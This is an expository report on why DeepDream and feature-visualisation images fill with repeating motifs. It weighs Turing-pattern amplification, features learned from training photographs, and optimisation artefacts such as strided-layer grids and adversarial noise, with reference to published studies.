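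Turing patterns can form without diffusing chemicals. In *Studies of Turing pattern formation in zebrafish skin*, Kondo, Watanabe and Miyazawa (2021) describe stripes that arise when pigment cells touch one another with short and long protrusions. As in Turing's model, these interactions produce activation at short range and inhibition at long range. Kondo's own model keeps only this feature and represents it with a kernel, a curve that shows how strongly one point promotes or suppresses another at each distance. The kernel's Fourier transform predicts the spacing of the pattern. The model produces stripes or mazes if the positive and negative parts of the kernel nearly cancel, and spots or a mesh otherwise.

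The filter [−1, 0, 2, 0, −1] from the ring is a kernel of this type, since it is positive at the centre, negative two places away, and its weights sum to zero. For any filter, multiplying by CᵀC applies a kernel whose central value is the sum of the filter's squared weights, which is positive and larger than any other value in the kernel. The kernel's values add up to the square of the sum of the filter's weights. If the filter's positive and negative weights cancel, as they roughly do in a filter that detects edges, this total is near zero, so the values around the centre must add up to a negative number. Gradient ascent with an edge filter therefore includes both short-range activation and longer-range inhibition. With a blurring filter, the kernel is positive throughout and the image drifts towards a uniform shade.

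One zebrafish experiment resembles starting a dream from new noise. After researchers killed the pigment cells and let them regrow, the stripes on the tail fin came back with the same spacing but in a disordered, maze-like layout, according to Kondo and colleagues. Interactions between cells determine the spacing and chance determines the layout, much as the filter determines the spacing and the noise determines the layout in the single-filter model of dreaming.

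### A trained network as a cellular automaton

All of this assumes a fixed matrix C, which a deep network with rectification does not have. The closest substitute is its Jacobian J, a table of how fast each response in a layer changes with each pixel. A small change ε to the image changes the layer's responses by about Jε.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for the faint pattern that most disturbs a layer's responses when added to any of 64 photographs. They combined the photographs' Jacobians and used a generalised power iteration, which needed only about sixty rounds. When the pattern and the disturbance are both measured by sums of squares, the method reduces to ordinary power iteration on JᵀJ. They noted that some of their patterns looked surprisingly similar to images that other researchers had made by maximising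 responses in GoogLeNet's first layer, and considered the two methods related in spirit.

If the network has no bias terms, its responses to an image x scale with the image's contrast and equal Jx, where J is the Jacobian of the responses at x. The gradient of the DeepDream objective is then JᵀJx, so dreaming is power iteration on the matrix JᵀJ, which the program recomputes from the current image at every step.

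Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, noticed that Khrulkov and Oseledets's patterns look like Turing patterns and derived a reason. They start from the version of power iteration in which every pixel of the pattern has the same strength and only its sign can vary:

ε ← sign(JᵀJε).

For a stack of convolutions with rectification, J is a product DₗMₗ…D₂M₂D₁M₁. Each D contains only ones and zeros, with a one where rectification lets a response through and a zero where it blocks it. Each M is a convolution and is the same for every photograph, so J depends on the photograph only through the Ds.

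Tursynbek and colleagues then average over many photographs. In the first layer, JᵀJ is M₁ᵀD₁M₁. If every response is on for the same fraction c₁ of the photographs, the average is c₁M₁ᵀM₁, so the nonlinearity contributes only the constant c₁. The matrix M₁ᵀM₁ is the CᵀC of the single-filter argument. For deeper layers, they work outwards from the first. Averaging over each new D multiplies the matrix, entry by entry, by a table of how often each pair of responses is on together. If that table depends only on the displacement between the two responses, the result is again a convolution.

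The update is now ε ← sign(Y ⋆ ε), where Y is a fixed kernel and ⋆ stands for convolution. This is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all use the same rule to update from their neighbours. In 1984 David Young modelled the skin patterns of vertebrates with a rule of this form. His kernel gives positive weights to cells within an inner radius and negative weights to cells in a surrounding ring, and the weights sum to zero.

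The derivation needs three assumptions about the network:

- All responses in a layer are on about equally often.
- Whether a response is on in one layer is independent of which responses are on in other layers.
- How often two responses in the same layer are on together depends only on the displacement between them.

It also leaves out pooling and skip connections and neglects effects at the borders.

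Tursynbek and colleagues checked the first two assumptions on VGG-19, a network with sixteen convolutional layers. In the first six layers, the average fraction of responses that were on ranged from 65% down to 31%, with a spread of 8% to 17% around each average, which is uneven but not badly so. To test the second assumption, they measured how often corresponding responses in neighbouring layers were in the same state. This rose from 48% for the first two layers to 61% for the seventh and eighth. Independent responses should agree 50% of the time if they are on half the time, but the paper used 50% as the benchmark even where they were not, which makes the deeper layers look increasingly dependent. In layers five and six, responses are on 36% and 33% of the time, so independent responses would agree 55% of the time, matching the measured figure. The figures for the earlier pairs of layers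 are also within a percentage point of what independence predicts. This check therefore supports the assumption better than they claimed, although a layer-wide average could hide dependence between particular responses.

They defended the third assumption by arguing that no position should be special over a large enough batch of photographs. This can only be roughly true of ImageNet, where the main object is usually near the centre. The patterns are better evidence. They hardly changed when Tursynbek and colleagues swapped the photographs for others, or even for white images, so the filters matter much more than the photographs in this procedure.

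The derivation shows that the update is approximately a convolution followed by a sign function. It does not show that the update must produce Turing patterns. The centre of Y is always positive, but the trained weights determine whether Y has an inhibiting surround.

### Pattern size and depth

By this argument, deeper layers should also produce larger patterns. Two pixels affect each other's updates only if some neuron has both in its receptive field. If the receptive field is r pixels wide, the kernel Y reaches at most r − 1 pixels in each direction, which is 2 pixels for a first layer of three-by-three filters. Each additional layer widens the receptive field, so the kernel can reach further.

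Tursynbek and colleagues ran the iteration on each of the first 15 layers of VGG-19. The pattern's features typically grew larger with depth, as they had predicted, though they judged this from the images and did not report measured sizes. The result also cannot separate the effect of extra convolutions from that of VGG-19's pooling layers, which the derivation omits and which widen receptive fields considerably. A kernel's reach sets only an upper limit on feature size, since a kernel that extends over 100 pixels can still amplify fine stripes most. The VGG-19 images suggest that the trained filters use at least some of the extra reach.

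Tursynbek and colleagues also made patterns with small automata of this kind, without using a network's Jacobian, and then kept only the strongest spatial frequencies in each. Most patterns looked nearly unchanged, so a few waves accounted for almost everything visible in them. One group, made for Inception v3, changed noticeably.

### Where the comparison with chemistry fails

The amplification argument is in one respect stronger for dreamed images than for animal skin, because dreaming climbs an objective and chemical systems generally do not. In a chemical system, a growing wave does not always lead to a lasting pattern. *Turing instabilities are not enough to ensure pattern formation* (2023) presents four models in which waves grow from one uniform state while a second uniform state is also stable. *Beyond activator-inhibitor networks* describes how the young pattern can then collapse,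 as its troughs sink past a critical level, fall to zero, and pull the rest of the pattern down with them. Gradient ascent with small enough steps cannot undo its progress in this way, because the score never falls.

The matrix also changes during a dream. Tursynbek and colleagues average JᵀJ over photographs and then keep it fixed, but a dreaming program recomputes it from the image it is changing. This may matter little at the start, because noise is statistically the same everywhere and so switches responses on and off similarly in every region. Once a motif begins to form, it switches on a particular set of responses, and the matrix around it then differs from the matrix elsewhere. Different regions can then amplify different motifs, which would help explain why dreams from higher layers often contain several kinds of animal.

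The most serious difference is that a deep-layer motif such as an eye combines many waves, whose light and dark bands have to line up at the pupil and the rim. Under the linear update, each wave keeps the random position it had in the noise. Linear growth can therefore turn noise into stripes, but forming an eye takes nonlinear responses, which make the growth of one wave depend on the positions of the others. The theory of growth rates explains periodic textures well, but it explains at most the first few steps towards anything more complex.

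Purely local updates can produce images that strongly activate a trained vision network, so locality does not limit this view. In *Self-Organising Textures*, Niklasson and Mordvintsev (2021) trained cellular automata to grow textures that do this, with each cell reacting only to its neighbours. But these rules came from training against a vision network, whereas Turing's waves need only the right balance of activation and inhibition.

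### Why an ostrich gets several heads

Repeated object parts can be explained more simply, without relying on waves. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, maximised the responses of class neurons, such as the one for "ostrich", in a close variant of AlexNet. They noted that each step often both intensifies the ostriches already in the image and draws new fragments of ostrich, such as extra heads, elsewhere. The gradient does not distinguish changes that strengthen an existing head from changes that start a new one, so a program that follows it makes both.

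Copies of a motif that start faint don't stay faint. Suppose a channel responds weakly at many places in the noise and the program maximises the sum of squared responses. As long as each response is proportional to the strength of the motif under it, every copy grows by the same factor per step. If that factor is 1.5, a copy that starts with a tenth of another's response is about six steps behind. The stronger copy stops growing when its pixels reach the limits of the colour scale, and the weaker one catches up. Where rectification blocks the response, the gradient is zero until the image nearby changes, so copies don't appear everywhere.

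A class neuron in AlexNet is harder to explain. The network's last layers are fully connected and have separate weights for each position, so extra heads are not guaranteed to raise the neuron's response the way extra copies raise a sum over positions. The images still filled with fragments. Nguyen and colleagues also observed, in line with earlier work, that neurons in convolutional layers often produce a single centred object, while neurons in fully connected layers are more likely to produce several. This fits the account, since a convolutional neuron has a limited receptive field, which leaves less room for new starts.

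Their remedy, centre-biased regularisation, is a schedule that gives the centre of the image more updates than the edges. It grew out of a preliminary finding that very strong smoothing produced one blurry, centred object. The schedule has five phases:

- In the first three, of 150 iterations each, the smoothing and the step size both decrease. The canvas grows from 227 to 327 pixels wide, and the program updates only patches centred near its middle.
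- In the fourth, of 30 iterations, only the central part of the gradient counts, so the object gets sharper while the edges stay as they are.
- In the fifth, of 10 iterations, updates can again fall anywhere, to even out the sharpness.

The resulting images had far fewer duplicated fragments, though Nguyen and colleagues warned that the method does not guarantee a single object. They compared the images by eye, a judgement they called subjective. Adding the schedule to runs that started from averaged photographs did not substantially improve the results, perhaps because those starting images already suggest a centred object.

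The program maximised the same class neuron with and without the schedule, but the number of copies changed, so the objective alone does not determine that number. This suggests that the update process plays a role. Some of the effect is trivial, because a program that barely updates the edges can hardly draw ostriches there. The preliminary finding is more informative, because smoothing acts on the whole image and does not forbid a second object, yet only one remained. On the amplification view, smoothing removes small fragments before they can grow. But smoothing also limits which images the program can reach, so the finding does not distinguish this view from the view that repeats come from loose constraints.

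### Why zooming adds detail at every scale

A given layer amplifies patterns of a certain size in pixels, and that size stays the same when the image is enlarged. Zooming in makes existing patterns larger than that size and leaves room for new ones.

If the layer most strongly amplifies stripes four pixels apart, the four octaves of the 2015 program leave stripes 11, 7.8, 5.6 and 4 pixels apart in the finished picture. The widest stripes come from the smallest image size. In the linear model no growth factor is below 1, so later steps do not erase the earlier stripes. When the starting image is noise, each larger version also restores fine grain that the smaller versions had lost, and new stripes can grow from that grain.

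The loop that makes the zooming animations extends this indefinitely. In the code that Jovian hosts, a motif doubles in width roughly every 14 frames, so an eye that forms 20 pixels wide outgrows a 1,024-pixel frame after about 77 frames. Meanwhile, stretching makes the eye's interior smooth enough, at the layer's own scale, for new motifs to form inside it. A typical frame therefore contains motifs of many ages, and the oldest are the largest. Magnifying part of the frame reveals a similar mixture.

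Patterns within patterns can also form without zooming. In Kondo's model, a kernel whose Fourier transform has two positive peaks produces patterns with two spacings, and Kondo and colleagues point to similar nested markings on a guppy's tail fin and a Japanese moray eel. A layer with both fine and coarse filters could do the same at a single image size. However, the filters would limit how many sizes appear, whereas the zoom loop keeps adding new small motifs for as long as it runs.

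## The view that the patterns are features learned from the training images

Mordvintsev and colleagues, along with many later researchers, trace the eye shapes in these patterns to the photographs used in training. Neither a shared filter nor a feedback loop supplies the shape of an eye.

Proponents of this view argue by elimination. Random pixels contain no eyes, and the gradient that changes them depends on the current image and the network, whose weights come from training on photographs. If an eye appears, it most likely came from the photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reason similarly in *Zoom In* (2020). They treat a dreamed image as causal evidence about a neuron because the optimisation added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more.

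Another way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite it most. If the top photographs all show birds on branches, the neuron could be responding to the birds or the branches, as *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* points out. A program that starts from noise draws a branch only if branch-like pixels raise the neuron's response.

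### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known evidence is a set of four pictures in the *Inceptionism* post. Mordvintsev and colleagues maximised a network's response for the dumbbell class to see what the network had learned about dumbbells. The pictures showed dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

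This was a guess, since they reported no count of arms in the training photographs and no test on photographs of dumbbells alone. It is a good guess, though, because nothing about weight sharing, pooling, repeated updates or the image prior favours arms.

The example also illustrates the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates causes from mere correlates. Arms only accompany dumbbells in the world, but they are one of the causes of this network's "dumbbell" response because they raise it. Dreaming shows what drives the response, which can differ from what the label means.

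### Animals, buildings and cars

The same post shows pictures from two networks trained on different images. One, trained mostly on animals, turned clouds into hybrids that the engineers named "Pig-Snail" and "Camel-Bird". The other, the MIT network, filled random noise with buildings. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) describes the general pattern, in which networks trained on ImageNet produce dogs and networks trained on Places, the database of scene photographs used to train the MIT network, produce arches and windows.

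This comparison is not fully controlled, because the anim
images started from photographs of clouds and the building images from noise. *Places* (2016), the paper on the database, makes a cleaner comparison between two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places. The researchers found the photographs that most strongly activated each neuron and cut out the region inside its receptive field. In the last convolutional stage, the ImageNet network had more neurons for parts of objects, such as the heads of dogs and people, while the Places network had more for parts of scenes, such as beds, chairs and buildings. Because the two networks have the same architecture, the difference has to come from the photographs and their labels.

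The researchers also synthesised images for neurons in the same stage of a Places network and found them very similar to the cut-out regions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the synthesis used a generator, a second network that had already learned to make natural-looking pictures. *Feature Visualization* warns that with such a generator, it may be unclear which network a detail came from.

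*Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016) reports a third case, in which DeepDream brought out car features when the network had been trained on CompCars, a collection of car photographs.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest for which researchers trained networks such as GoogLeNet. The contest's training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions.

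The essay *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) connects this decision to the dreams. But dogs make up only 12% of the classes, which does not by itself explain why they dominate the pictures. The difficulty of telling 120 breeds apart probably matters more. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues report that an ImageNet network develops many neurons for dog features, which they attribute to the need to separate so many breeds. Under the DeepDream objective, a patch that looks slightly like a dog can therefore score on many channels at once, while a patch that looks like a teapot scores on few. If this is right, a network trained on the 2011 list of classes, before the swap, should produce fewer dogs.

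### How the motifs change with depth

If the motifs are learned features, they should become more complex in deeper layers, as the features do. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, checked this layer by layer. They maximised one response at a time while jittering the image and penalising roughness, with nearly the same settings throughout. They showed the first few filters of each layer instead of the most recognisable ones, which makes their pictures better evidence than most.

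In VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, the first layer produced coloured edges and blobs. The patterns from the third layer onwards were far more complex. Some brought to mind objects or parts of objects, but most had no clear meaning. In VGG-VD-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers, the patterns reached similar complexity more gradually. Those from its tenth and eleventh layers looked about as complex as those from VGG-M's fifth, and those from its last two looked more complex. The VGG-VD-16 images also contained many tiny blobs, which Mahendran and Vedaldi thought probably excited the very small filters of its first layer.

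Complexity increases with depth, but the lack of clear meaning is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the view, in which each motif is a recognisable fragment of a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that meaning may be spread over several responses at once, so no single response needs to correspond to a nameable thing.

Whole classes were easier to recognise. Maximising the responses for "tree frog", "black swan" and "goose" produced images with several easily recognisable parts, or even several whole animals, though the parts were scrambled. In VGG-VD-16 the parts were also larger, with visible feathers and rough frog skin.

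Mahendran and Vedaldi interpret the scrambling as a sign of invariance, meaning that the response hardly changes when the object moves, turns or is partly hidden. In a separate experiment that supports this interpretation, they searched for images that produced nearly the same responses in a late layer of VGG-VD as a given photograph. For photographs of a monkey and a spoonbill, the search returned images with multiple copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

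### One texture per filter

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Every Filter Extracts a Specific Texture in Convolutional Neural Networks*, make a bolder claim, which they put in their title. They used VGG-19 and a method called feature map inversion, a feature map being what this report calls a channel. It has three steps:

- Run a photograph through the network and record the responses A[i, j, c] in one layer.
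- Build a target in which the chosen channel holds the sum of all the channels at each position, and every other channel holds zero.
- Change an image until its responses come as close as possible to the target.

They did this for two photographs, one of the Golden Gate Bridge and one of a riverfront in Germany. They show the first five channels from each of five layers, ranging from the second convolution to the fourteenth. Each channel produced its own texture, which was the same for both photographs. Textures from low layers had one dominant colour and simple structure, while those from high layers had more colours and more intricate shapes.

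Twenty-five filters are weak evidence for a claim about all 5,504 filters in VGG-19. The larger problem is that the target largely builds in the repetition. In a layer with 512 channels, the sum is zero only at positions where all 512 are inactive, which is probably rare in a photograph. The target therefore requires the chosen channel to respond almost everywhere, so an image that meets it has to contain the channel's motif almost everywhere.

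The differences between channels are more informative. Within a layer, every channel had to match the same pattern of responses, yet each produced a different texture, so the texture must depend on the filter. This supports the view that learned filters determine which motif appears, but it does not independently explain why the motif repeats.

### The fur detector

A single dream can also mislead viewers about what a filter has learned. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel in a middle layer of GoogLeNet whose first image showed eyes above downward-curving edges. From that image, a reasonable person would have concluded that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads.

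The researchers then made several images at once and rewarded them for being different. For each image they computed a table of how strongly each pair of channels responds together, called a Gram matrix:

G[c, d] = Σ A[i, j, c] · A[i, j, d],

with the sum running over all positions. They added a diversity term to the objective, which lowers the score when two images have similar tables. Because the sum ignores where the responses occur, moving the same motifs around an image barely changes its table. The images have to differ in what they contain.

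Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them showed fur. The photographs that activated the channel most strongly were broadly consistent with this, and they included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

Other channels responded to a variety of objects. One responded to several kinds of ball, and another to cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues insist that the second channel is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron like this, with several unrelated triggers, is called polysemantic. The neurons studied in *Curve Detectors*, by contrast, produced curves every time, even with a diversity term.

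The fur example weakens the argument from elimination but does not refute it. Everything in the first image, including the eyes, may well have raised the channel's response, but eyes were not necessary for a strong response. A single dream shows only one combination that works, so it takes several to find out which parts matter. The diversity term can also add unrelated things to the images because it pushes them to differ, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example of such an artefact.

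### Superstimuli

Dreamed motifs look exaggerated compared with the photographs they supposedly come from. To explain this, researchers borrow the term "superstimulus" from the study of animal behaviour, where it means an artificial object that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. Evans compares dreamed images to superstimuli because they are simpler than the training photographs and activate the network strongly.

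In *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) divided a unit's response to an optimised image by its highest response to any of 1,431,167 ImageNet pictures, and called the image a super stimulus if the ratio was above 1. One unit in the output layer of a close variant of AlexNet had a response of 72.42 to its optimised image and 40.55 to the best photograph, a ratio of about 1.8. They tested 100 units in each of four layers in seven networks, including one trained on Places, and found super stimuli for the vast majority of units. The optimised image for the "loudspeaker" unit had features reminiscent of loudspeakers but showed no realistic object.

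Their method bred images with a genetic algorithm and a generator instead of following gradients from raw pixels, so the effect evidently does not depend on one procedure. It also appears in models of the brain. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimised image raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a portrait photograph did, though the comparison used only one portrait.

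Superstimuli are unsurprising because training adjusts a network's responses to photographs and does little to directly limit its responses to other images. A detector that responds more strongly to rounder, darker or shinier eyes in photographs can respond even more strongly to eyes that are rounder, darker and shinier than any real ones.

This explains why the patterns are exaggerated, but not why they repeat. *Curve Detectors* reports that simple drawings of curves could push a neuron's response up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, without needing to cover the image in curves. When the objective sums over positions, repeating a pattern becomes another way to score higher than the photographs.

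The comparison with animal behaviour also raises the question of whether the image that most excites a neuron is typical of what it ordinarily responds to. For curve detectors, it seems to be. For *Curve Detectors*, co-author Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the neuron's responses, and the pictures that excited it most strongly reliably contained curves. But this result for one neuron in an early layer is weak evidence about a neuron for dogs' heads, whose most exciting images might be much less like its ordinary input.

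### What a change of training photographs leaves unexplained

Changing the training photographs changes the motif, which is strong evidence that the network learns eyes and arches from them. But buildings crowd the image just as animals do, so the difference between the two sets of photographs cannot be what causes the crowding.

Networks trained on either set could still have learned to favour repetition, because photographs contain plenty of it, in fur, feathers and rows of windows. A channel that has learned façades may well have learned rows too. This explanation works better for arches than for eyes. Russakovsky and colleagues counted the labelled objects in ImageNet photographs and found an average of 1.61 per picture, with each object filling 35.8% of the area. If dreams copied the layout of these photographs, they would show one or two large dogs. The training photographs may therefore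 explain why eyes appear in a dream, but they don't explain well why there are dozens of them.

Within this view, invariance comes closest to explaining the crowding. If a late layer responds almost equally to one monkey and to a jumble of monkey parts, it does little to prevent extra parts. But something else, such as the objective or the update process, still has to add them.

The simplest motifs hardly depend on which photographs a network is trained on. According to *Zoom In*, some low-level features, such as curve detectors, also form in networks trained on Places. Every large collection of photographs contains curves, so swapping one collection for another cannot show whether the photographs cause these motifs. Using a network with random weights is a better test.

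### The reply that a texture detector should look like a texture

Defenders of this view answer the complaint that it leaves repetition unexplained by arguing that the repetition is part of what the network learned. A channel that detects fur, for example, would respond to fur anywhere in its receptive field, however the tufts were arranged, so a picture covered in fur would represent it accurately. A single tuft on a grey background would wrongly suggest that the channel detects an isolated object.

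The reply is convincing for fur, and for the grids, honeycombs, spots and webs that Evans lists among the motifs of GoogLeNet's earlier layers. But it shouldn't be extended to every repeating image. The channel objective is higher for an image with many heads even if the channel detects one complete head at a time, so a crowded image produced with that objective can't show whether the channel detects a texture or an object.

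The neuron objective is more informative because it does not reward extra copies. Optimizing for a texture detector should fill its receptive field with texture, while optimizing for a detector of whole heads should produce one head. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune observed that neurons in convolutional layers often yield a single centred object, which suggests that many of them are not texture detectors.

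In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a GoogLeNet neuron that fired for photographs of dogs' heads but might have been detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Its dreamed image showed snout, eyes and fur arranged together, and Olah concluded that it detects something more like a head.

The connections between neurons support a similar conclusion for other dog detectors. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues mainly found two mirrored pathways, one for dogs' heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other before a later neuron combines them. The network could instead have recognised heads from any angle by looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. The later neuron's dreamed image has impossible geometry, even though the pathways feeding it are sensitive to where the snout is. A detector that uses the arrangement of parts can therefore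 produce a scrambled image, so a scrambled dream is limited evidence that the network ignores layout. How much classifiers rely on texture when they label photographs is a separate dispute that needs evidence from photographs.

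## The view that the patterns are artefacts of loosely constrained optimisation

The eyes and arches in published dreams rarely come from plain gradient ascent. Starting from random pixels and only strengthening one response usually produces harsh, fine-grained noise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* shows this for the "bell pepper" neuron of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. CaffeNet labels the resulting image a bell pepper, but nothing in it looks like one. Recognisable motifs tend to stay hidden in the noise unless the program uses an image prior or some other constraint.

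Constraints on the optimisation change the image so much that they may also affect whether it repeats. Part of the argument concerns fine grids, which strided and pooling layers introduce into the gradient regardless of what the network has learned. The stronger claim is that eyes and arches multiply because a loosely constrained optimisation does not limit how many appear.

### How a strided layer makes a grid

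A program finds the gradient by working backwards from the responses to the pixels. Each pixel's gradient is a sum over the responses it contributed to, so a pixel that contributed to more responses can get a larger gradient.

Take a row of nine pixels and the filter [1, 1, 1] with stride two. The filter fits at four positions:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, y₂ = x₃ + x₄ + x₅, y₃ = x₅ + x₆ + x₇, y₄ = x₇ + x₈ + x₉.

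If the objective is the sum of the four responses, the gradient for the nine pixels is

1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1.

The filter only blurs, yet every step adds stripes two pixels apart, even if the starting row is uniform. With stride one, every pixel away from the ends would get the same gradient of 3.

In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) call this uneven overlap. It occurs whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others, in a checkerboard pattern. Further layers can add coarser grids. With a second layer of the same kind, the gradient along a row runs 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, repeating every four pixels.

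Uniform overlap does not guarantee a smooth gradient either. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a two-by-two filter with stride two, which covers every pixel exactly once. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so the gradient of the summed responses is −1 at one pixel in every block of four and 1 at the rest.

Max pooling adds a less regular kind of fine pattern, because it passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each block. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the fine detail in the gradient at each layer of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. The amount of detail jumped at every max-pooling layer, and there was clearly less of it with average pooling. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so at least some of this detail does not come from the training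 photographs.

Whether the finished image contains a grid depends on the constraint. In the nine-pixel example, the best row under a fixed norm is a copy of the gradient, so the grid is optimal. If the only limit is on each pixel's value, as in the 2015 procedure, the best row is uniformly bright. The pixels with gradient 2 reach the limit before the others, so the grid is present only if the run stops early. In that case it is an artefact in the strict sense, because a better-scoring image doesn't have it.

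The grid also seems to matter little for classification, since two networks can evidently classify photographs about equally well and still produce different amounts of grid in a dream. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first of a network's strided convolutions with smoother layers trained to imitate the originals. The ImageNet accuracy of ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet50, fell only from 73.29% to 73.12%, and the gradients became less noisy.

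### The link to adversarial examples

Strides and pooling may not account for all the fine noise. *Feature Visualization* connects this noise with adversarial examples, which are photographs with faint changes that alter a network's output. Both come from following the gradient with few constraints on the result, and both contain patterns that strongly activate the network but don't occur in ordinary photographs.

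Such patterns can be so faint because small changes to many pixels add up. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. Suppose the gradient has the same size g at each of them, with a positive or negative sign. If the program changes every value by a small amount ε in the direction of its gradient, the response rises by about 150,528εg. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the response by only √150,528 · εg, or about 388εg. The coordinated change is therefore about 388 times as effective, although no single pixel looks much different.

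Gradient ascent can thus raise a response a long way without forming an eye, but the resulting noise doesn't necessarily repeat. Although a checkerboard is periodic, much adversarial noise has no obvious period, so this link better explains why unrestrained dreams are unreadable than why they repeat. The noise also depends on the network and is less common in adversarially trained ones.

### What the usual remedies do to repetition

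Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a program can subtract it from the objective as a penalty. Black and white stripes one pixel wide have an edge at every pixel. Stripes 20 pixels wide have an edge only every 20 pixels, so they incur a twentieth of the penalty. Large motifs also incur a small penalty because they have few edges for their area. If the objective sums responses over positions, a second eye adds as much to the score as the first and incurs the same penalty, so if adding the first eye improved the result, adding the second does too.

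Blurring the image at every step also weakens fine patterns, but it can leave coarser repeating ones in their place. When a long row is blurred with the weights [¼, ½, ¼] after each step, using the filter [1, 0, −1] and η = 0.25, the fastest-growing stripes are about 5.7 pixels apart instead of four, and they still grow by a factor of 1.88 per step. Both blurring and total variation weaken real edges along with the noise.

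Jitter acts directly on the grid. In the nine-pixel example, shifting the row by one pixel swaps the pixels that count once with those that count twice. Averaged over both positions, every pixel away from the ends has a gradient of 1.5, which removes the stripes. Odena and colleagues ran DeepDream with the network at a fixed position, which produced severe artefacts, and then at a different position each step, which reduced them. Jitter does not limit the number of eyes, however, because shifting the image leaves each eye intact.

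Preconditioning changes how fast different patterns grow, without adding a penalty. *Feature Visualization* stores the image as waves, scaled so that each would carry equal energy in a typical photograph. The amplitude of waves in photographs is roughly inversely proportional to their spatial frequency. With plain gradient ascent and equal gradients, a wave that repeats 10 times across the image therefore changes 100 times as fast as one that repeats 100 times.

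Colours need a similar correction because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. The program factors the measured table of colour correlations as LLᵀ and optimises a vector z for each wave, with colour = Lz. The optimisation then changes overall brightness more readily than it shifts the image towards garish colours.

Preconditioning leaves the objective and its peaks unchanged, but the image may end up at a different peak. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a restraint. Its images kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that the search had not finished. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce fine patterns when every other restraint was off.

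The 2017 recipe combines preconditioning with random transformations. It runs for 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05. Before each step, the program does the following in order:

- pads the image by 16 pixels
- shifts it by up to 16 pixels
- rescales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
- rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
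- shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

These changes remove the effect of patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, but an eye keeps its effect. Nothing in the procedure limits how many eyes appear.

Researchers still use these methods. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adopts the 2017 approach, and *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and applies random transformations and penalties on total variation and large pixel values. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies similar constraints to image-generating models and divides each frequency component of the gradient by its frequency.

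Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, show how much the choice of variables to optimise can matter. They maximised the match between an image and a written description, as scored by CLIP, a model trained to pair images with captions. Changing pixels directly gave adversarial noise. Random shifts, added noise and averaging over three CLIP models brought in some structure. They then built the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the frame to the full 224 by 224, and optimised all the layers at once. This produced coherent scenes with the same balance of spatial frequencies as photographs.

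A coarse layer helps because its gradient sums over many pixels, and the light and dark parts of a fine pattern cancel in the sum. The objective was the same each time, so the experiment is good evidence that the method produces the noise, but it is weaker evidence about repeated motifs. For one set of pictures, Fort and Whitaker also had to steer away from the phrase "multiple exposure" to prevent what they call image stacking, so balanced frequencies were apparently not always enough to give a single clean scene.

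Learned generators restrict the search much more. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes a method in which a generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image, and gradient ascent changes the code instead of the pixels. A small change to the code changes many pixels together, so gradient ascent can't easily add a stray beak in a corner. The resulting images have more natural colours and more realistic overall structure.

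### Fixing the strength of every wave

The 2017 recipe often fails on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, which compares patches of an image instead of sliding filters over it. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the spectrum of the resulting images had far more energy at high frequencies than that of photographs. They did not see this excess in older convolutional networks such as VGG.

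Their method, MACO, makes the excess impossible. It writes the image as

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, r holds the amplitude of every wave and φ holds the phases. The program sets r to the average for ImageNet photographs and changes only φ.

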